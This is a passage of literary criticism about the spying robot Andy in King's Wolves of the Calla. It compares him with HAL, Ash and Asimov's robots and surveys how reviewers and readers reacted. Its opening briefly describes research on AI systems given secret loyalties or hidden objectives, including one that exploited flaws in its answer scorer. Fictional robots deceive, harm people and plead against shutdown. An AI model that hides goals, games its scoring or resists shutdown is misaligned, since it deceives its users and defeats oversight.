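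King wrote the book before modern AI systems existed, but some recent research on them concerns a similar danger. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that people with access to an AI system's development could give it a secret loyalty to themselves, which its other users would find hard to detect. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a concealed goal, and three of the four teams asked to identify the goal succeeded. Andy differs from these systems in several ways. His secret is a numbered rule, which he recites when anyone asks, and a password switches him off. A language model's goals are spread through billions of learned numbers, with no directive to look up. The model in the experiment also had no secret employer. It had learned to exploit flaws in the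 system that scored its answers, which can be explained without supposing that it despised its users.

C-3PO, the golden robot from *Star Wars* (1977), is the obvious source for Andy's manner. He is polite and fussy, and he tells people things they don't want to hear. Like Andy, he uses his programming as an excuse, as when he objects to posing as a god in *Return of the Jedi*. Unlike Andy, he has no hidden orders. He works for whoever owns him, complains about it loudly, and would be a poor spy. The resemblance helps Andy deceive readers as well as the villagers, since it suggests that he is comic relief. King is open about his borrowings elsewhere in the book. *A Read of The Dark Tower* notes that Eddie recognizes the Wolves' light-sticks from *Star Wars* and their looks from Doctor Doom, the Marvel villain. The flying grenades are stamped "Harry Potter Model".

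The rules built into Asimov's robots ought to make a friendly betrayer impossible. Asimov was bored with stories in which robots destroy their creator, a plot he called a "dull hundred-times-told tale" in a passage quoted by the technology writer Roger Clarke, so he invented robots governed by the Three Laws of Robotics. As TV Tropes gives them, a robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that first law, and it must also protect itself. Asimov's robots thus take orders from people in general, and his readers know the rules in advance. The suspense comes from working out how a robot that is behaving strangely could still be following them. In "Runaround" (1942), a robot caught between an order and a danger to itself runs in circles and babbles Gilbert and Sullivan, much as Nigel babbles numbers.

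Andy breaks Asimov's first law both by action and by inaction. He hurts Slightman's elbow to make a point, and he stands smiling while Tian chokes on the reins. King applies the "Asimov" label to Nigel but doesn't tell us whether Andy was ever the same kind of robot. In Asimov's *The Naked Sun* (1957), the detective realizes that a murderer could get around the laws by having one robot prepare a poison and another serve it, with neither knowing what it was doing. Andy, however, knows what he is doing, because he tells Slightman that his future depends on the gunslingers' deaths.

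HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is calm and polite, but he kills all but one of his crew. He takes his orders from the mission's planners on Earth, who have told him the real purpose of the voyage and kept it from the two astronauts who are awake. The audience discovers that HAL is dangerous before the astronauts do, when he reads their lips, but learns about the secret orders only when a recorded briefing plays as the surviving astronaut finishes disconnecting him. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name explains that HAL broke down because he had to conceal the truth. This makes him more like Nigel than like Andy, who seems to thrive on concealment. HAL and Andy both plead with the man who is shutting them down, and HAL says that he is afraid. Many viewers feel sorry for HAL, but Eddie, who has spent a week thinking about what Andy did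 to the children, happily goes along with the plan to bury Andy under a toilet.

The closest match to Andy is Ash, the science officer in Ridley Scott's *Alien* (1979). The company that employs him puts him on a cargo ship shortly before its voyage home. When the ship picks up a lethal creature, Ash secretly protects it. The heroine, Ripley, later finds the company's order to bring the creature back even if the crew dies. Ash attacks her, and the crew and the audience learn that he is a robot only when another crewman knocks his head loose. Ash also goes beyond his orders. After he is wrecked, he says that he admires the creature's purity, which no one ordered him to do, just as no one ordered Andy to make fun of Slightman.

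Ash looks human, so his shipmates don't know there is a machine on board to suspect. But the villagers have seen Andy's metal body, with the maker's name on the chest, every day of their lives, and he has told them openly that he won't discuss some things without a password. Ripley is fighting for her life within moments of learning Ash's orders, whereas Jake finds out about Andy at the Dogan well before the raid. For more than a week afterward, the gunslingers have to keep smiling at Andy and listening to their horoscopes.

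## How did critics and readers respond to Andy?

Most critics who reviewed *Wolves of the Calla* when it came out didn't mention Andy. They generally liked the book but had reservations about its length and King's fondness for referring to his own work. It received a Locus Award nomination for best fantasy novel.

Of the reviews that don't mention Andy, the *New York Times* review comes closest. Its January 2004 headline, "The Quest for the North Central Positronics", refers to the company that built him, whose name is on his chest. The reviewer, Andrew O'Hehir, calls the company sinister and recommends Robin Furth's concordance to anyone trying to keep track of it. He found the novel "agreeable and modestly mysterious", but criticized its clunky dialogue, leaden humor and endless talk followed by very brief fights. He also asked why anyone should spend so long on the Calla's political intrigues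 when the place may not even be real. Given that view, he was unlikely to care much about Andy's spying on the town.

Publishers Weekly's *The Dark Tower V* promised fans high suspense and singled out Jake's coming of age. The reviewer for The A.V. Club, in *Stephen King: Wolves of the Calla*, thought the book self-indulgent but compelling, and listed robots among its ingredients, between the vampires and the dimension-hopping priests. In the Portland Mercury, Andrew Wright's *The Dark Tower V* put King near the top of his game but complained of "worrying tendencies towards the fanboyish". Wright thought that King solved the riddle of the children rather easily and used the pages he had saved to play with references to his other novels. (Wright also believed that the children disappear every year, and Publishers Weekly had the Wolves taking them to the Dark Tower, so neither reviewer seems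 to have studied the raids closely.)

None of these critics mentions Slightman either, nor does Vincent, so their omission of Andy probably doesn't reflect a low opinion of him. They had a few hundred words to explain four earlier books, a pregnant woman with a demon inside her, and a priest from a different novel. Identifying Andy and Slightman as spies would also have spoiled a surprise.

The exception is a Philadelphia Inquirer review that the Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine, reprinted in November 2003. The reviewer explains that Andy announces the Wolves' arrival and describes him as "a seemingly annoying but mostly benign robot", apparently left over from a dead civilization that may be our own. This description is wrong for the novel as a whole, but the reviewer was much more likely protecting the surprise than unaware of it. The reviewer had certainly read past the point where Andy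 is exposed, because the same review quotes Roland's thoughts after the battle. "Seemingly" also modifies the wrong adjective, perhaps on purpose, since Andy really is annoying and only seems benign.

### One reader's first time through

Suzanne Johnson's read-along is a much better record of how Andy affects a reader who doesn't already know about him. As an urban fantasy novelist, Johnson knows how writers hide things. She was reading King's series for the first time and wrote up her reactions every week, so the read-along preserves her wrong guesses.

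When she read the prologue in late 2012, she thought Andy looked like a cross between C-3PO and the Tin Man from *The Wizard of Oz*, both harmless characters. In her Reactor post on the prologue, she recognizes the words "North Central Positronics" from the earlier books but draws no conclusion about Andy from them. She does write down his prediction about bright coins and a dark lady, although she knows the villagers consider his horoscopes nonsense.

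By December, Johnson was enjoying Andy. In a post for Reactor, she joked that he belonged on *Chopped*, a television cooking contest, after the big meal that the gunslingers share with the party from the Calla. She found his conversation with Eddie "a pretty entertaining thing", especially his attempts to process words like "heaven" and "Tupperware". She also noted Eddie's impression that Andy is smug and complimented Eddie for asking who could have programmed him to keep quiet about the Wolves. Johnson already knew that Andy seemed to have feelings and that an unknown person had ordered him to keep a secret about the Wolves, but she treated this as an interesting puzzle and didn't accuse him of anything.

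She suspected the humans. In March 2013, writing about the scene where Jake sees Slightman and Andy talking by the river at night, she declared "I knew it!" because Slightman had been "shifty-eyed from the outset". Her comments in Reactor on that scene don't mention Andy, whose fixed smile can't give him away as Slightman's face can. A week later she called the meeting clandestine, and on April 8, in *A Read of The Dark Tower*, she observed that "wise young Jake" was becoming more and more suspicious of Andy. Her use of "wise" suggests that she had begun to agree with him.

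The April 8 post also shows how well King had hidden the other robots. Roland has just realized something important from the Wolves' horses all being exactly the same gray. Johnson complained that the answer should have been obvious but she couldn't see it. In the comments, a reader who evidently knew the answer told her to think like a farmer and asked whether she would ever see fifty identical cats. Another commenter, almost certainly Johnson, suggested that the horses were manufactured, that someone had tampered with their genes, or that she had been eating too much devil grass, the series' narcotic weed. She was told she was on the right track.

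So she had thought of artificial horses while reading a book with a robot in it, but when Roland finally reveals that the Wolves are robots, she responds in Reactor with "*Beats head on desk*". Nobody mentions Andy in the comments on the April post. The other comments are mostly about the chapter's treatment of women and King's habit of interrupting the story to address the reader.

The scene at the Dogan settled the matter for her. She wrote, "Uh huh, NOW we see the true color" of his heart, and the capitals suggest that she felt a little taken in. But in the same Reactor post, she chose her favorite Andy line so far, his apology from the bottom of his "admittedly hypothetical heart", and made a note to use it on her boss. Andy says this in the scene in which he makes Slightman scream, so she still found him funny after discovering that he was cruel, and the discovery may have helped, since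 the joke is better once you know that he isn't sorry.

Only the parade of children seems to have disturbed Johnson. Andy leads them through the village in a bawdy call-and-response song, written in an exaggerated Black dialect that reminds her of Detta Walker, the angriest of Susannah's personalities. Susannah is furious as she watches. Johnson wrote in Reactor that it was "just….WRONG" for the children to sing this and follow Andy "with these racial undertones", then added that this was probably the point. She objects both to the children's trust in a machine that is helping to destroy them and to the song, which would be unpleasant whoever led it. It is hard to tell how much of her discomfort was about Andy.

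After that, she wanted Andy punished. She correctly worked out from Eddie's story about the guns that the lock on Callahan's privy was meant for Andy. Before the ambush, she hoped to see him "get what's coming". She compared his progress announcements during the shutdown to a Windows update. In Reactor, she called the whole scene "VERY satisfying" and thanked King for it.

Her remark about whiny children shows that Andy's pleading irritated her more than it moved her. King encouraged this reaction by making Andy pity himself, since readers seldom feel sorry for someone who already feels sorry for himself. Andy also makes the outrageous claim that Eddie is a bad man, which makes Andy's fear easier to dismiss.

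With Andy out of action, Johnson turned her suspicion to Wayne Overholser, the rich farmer who had just volunteered to help. "I don't quite trust you," she told him. She was wrong again, as Overholser drives the lead wagon the next morning and joins the fighters. Months later, in Reactor's coverage of the last novel, she explained Susannah's distrust of Nigel by recalling "our robotic friend Andy", who had been "vengeful and nasty".

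### Other readers

David Cranmer, who wrote a weekly series on the books for Criminal Element, reacted to the meeting by the river in almost the opposite way. He took Andy's deceit for granted, calling him "Andy the deceitful robot (my coinage)", and treated Slightman's guilt as the open question, though he was willing to bet on it. The series had not yet reached the Dogan, but it was billed as a reread and asked commenters not to give anything away, so Cranmer may have known what was coming rather than guessed well.

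The novel has about 205,000 ratings on Goodreads, and roughly four in five are four or five stars. Reviewers there say much less about Andy than about Father Callahan, whose long story some loved and others wanted to skip. Ron, writing in 2021, names the robot only as the source of the news that the Wolves will come in thirty days, "so says Andy the Robot". Kathryn, in 2012, enjoyed not knowing "who was the snitch", and Dan, who reread the book in 2011, counted the Wolves' helper, whom he doesn't name, among the subplots that he thought made it good. Neither says whether the foreman or the robot surprised them more. Court Zierk's 2025 review has a section on the characters he loved and hated, which doesn't mention Andy.

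These people chose to write about the book, often after several readings, so they can't represent the public. Goodreads reviewers also try not to spoil plots, which makes it especially hard to tell why a review doesn't mention a secret traitor. One of them, LTJ, promises the biggest twist in the series so far but doesn't say what it is. The twist could be Andy, the Wolves' metal faces, or the discovery near the end that Callahan is a character in a novel.

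Still, the way Ron introduces Andy is common. Stephen Barkley did much the same on his blog in August 2026, asking how the villagers know that the Wolves are coming and answering, "Andy the messenger robot of course." Barkley also wrote that magic and technology "overlap in uneasy ways" in these books, which fairly describes a machine that tells accurate fortunes. But he doesn't say that Andy frightened him, and neither does Johnson, who jokes about Andy even when she is angry with him.

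### The borrowed parts

Readers who disliked the novel's borrowings mostly criticized the Wolves' lightsabers and "Harry Potter" grenades rather than Andy, even though he owes a good deal to C-3PO. This is probably because King points out the other borrowings in the text but not Andy's.

Johnson, who had disliked the *Wizard of Oz* material in the previous volume, laughed at the grenades because she loves Harry Potter. In a 2009 comment on the page *The Dark Tower V Wolves of the Calla Thoughts* on King's website, an anonymous visitor thought that the Wolves "had cool weapons". Baba, a Goodreads reviewer on a third reading, predicted that the references to twentieth-century culture would make the series age badly. In BookWyrm's *Review of 'Wolves of the Calla' on 'Goodreads'*, another reader found the pop-culture elements no less ridiculous than before, but thought the Calla more convincing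 than the earlier settings and praised its "fine merging of western aesthetic and decaying technology". Andy, an ancient robot who sings to farmers, is surely part of that, although the review doesn't name him.

O'Hehir suggests the borrowings have a purpose. He reads the *Star Wars* weapons and comic-book villains as debris from our world leaking into Mid-World as it becomes unstable. King also defends mixing genres in the novel itself. When Eddie and Susannah explain that people in their world like their westerns, mysteries and science fiction kept separate, Roland asks, "Does no one eat stew?" O'Hehir, the Inquirer's reviewer and Nataliya on Goodreads all quote the line, and Nataliya happily lists ranchers, robots and lightsabers together.

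The complaint closest to Andy is about how often the number nineteen comes up. Rhiannon, who compared reading the book to being handcuffed beside a dying campfire, wrote in 2011 that King had implied the number was significant, "So, so significant. Yawn." Andy cites Directive Nineteen when he refuses to talk about the Wolves. A reader as tired of the number as she was could easily take this for more numerology and miss that he has just admitted to keeping a secret.
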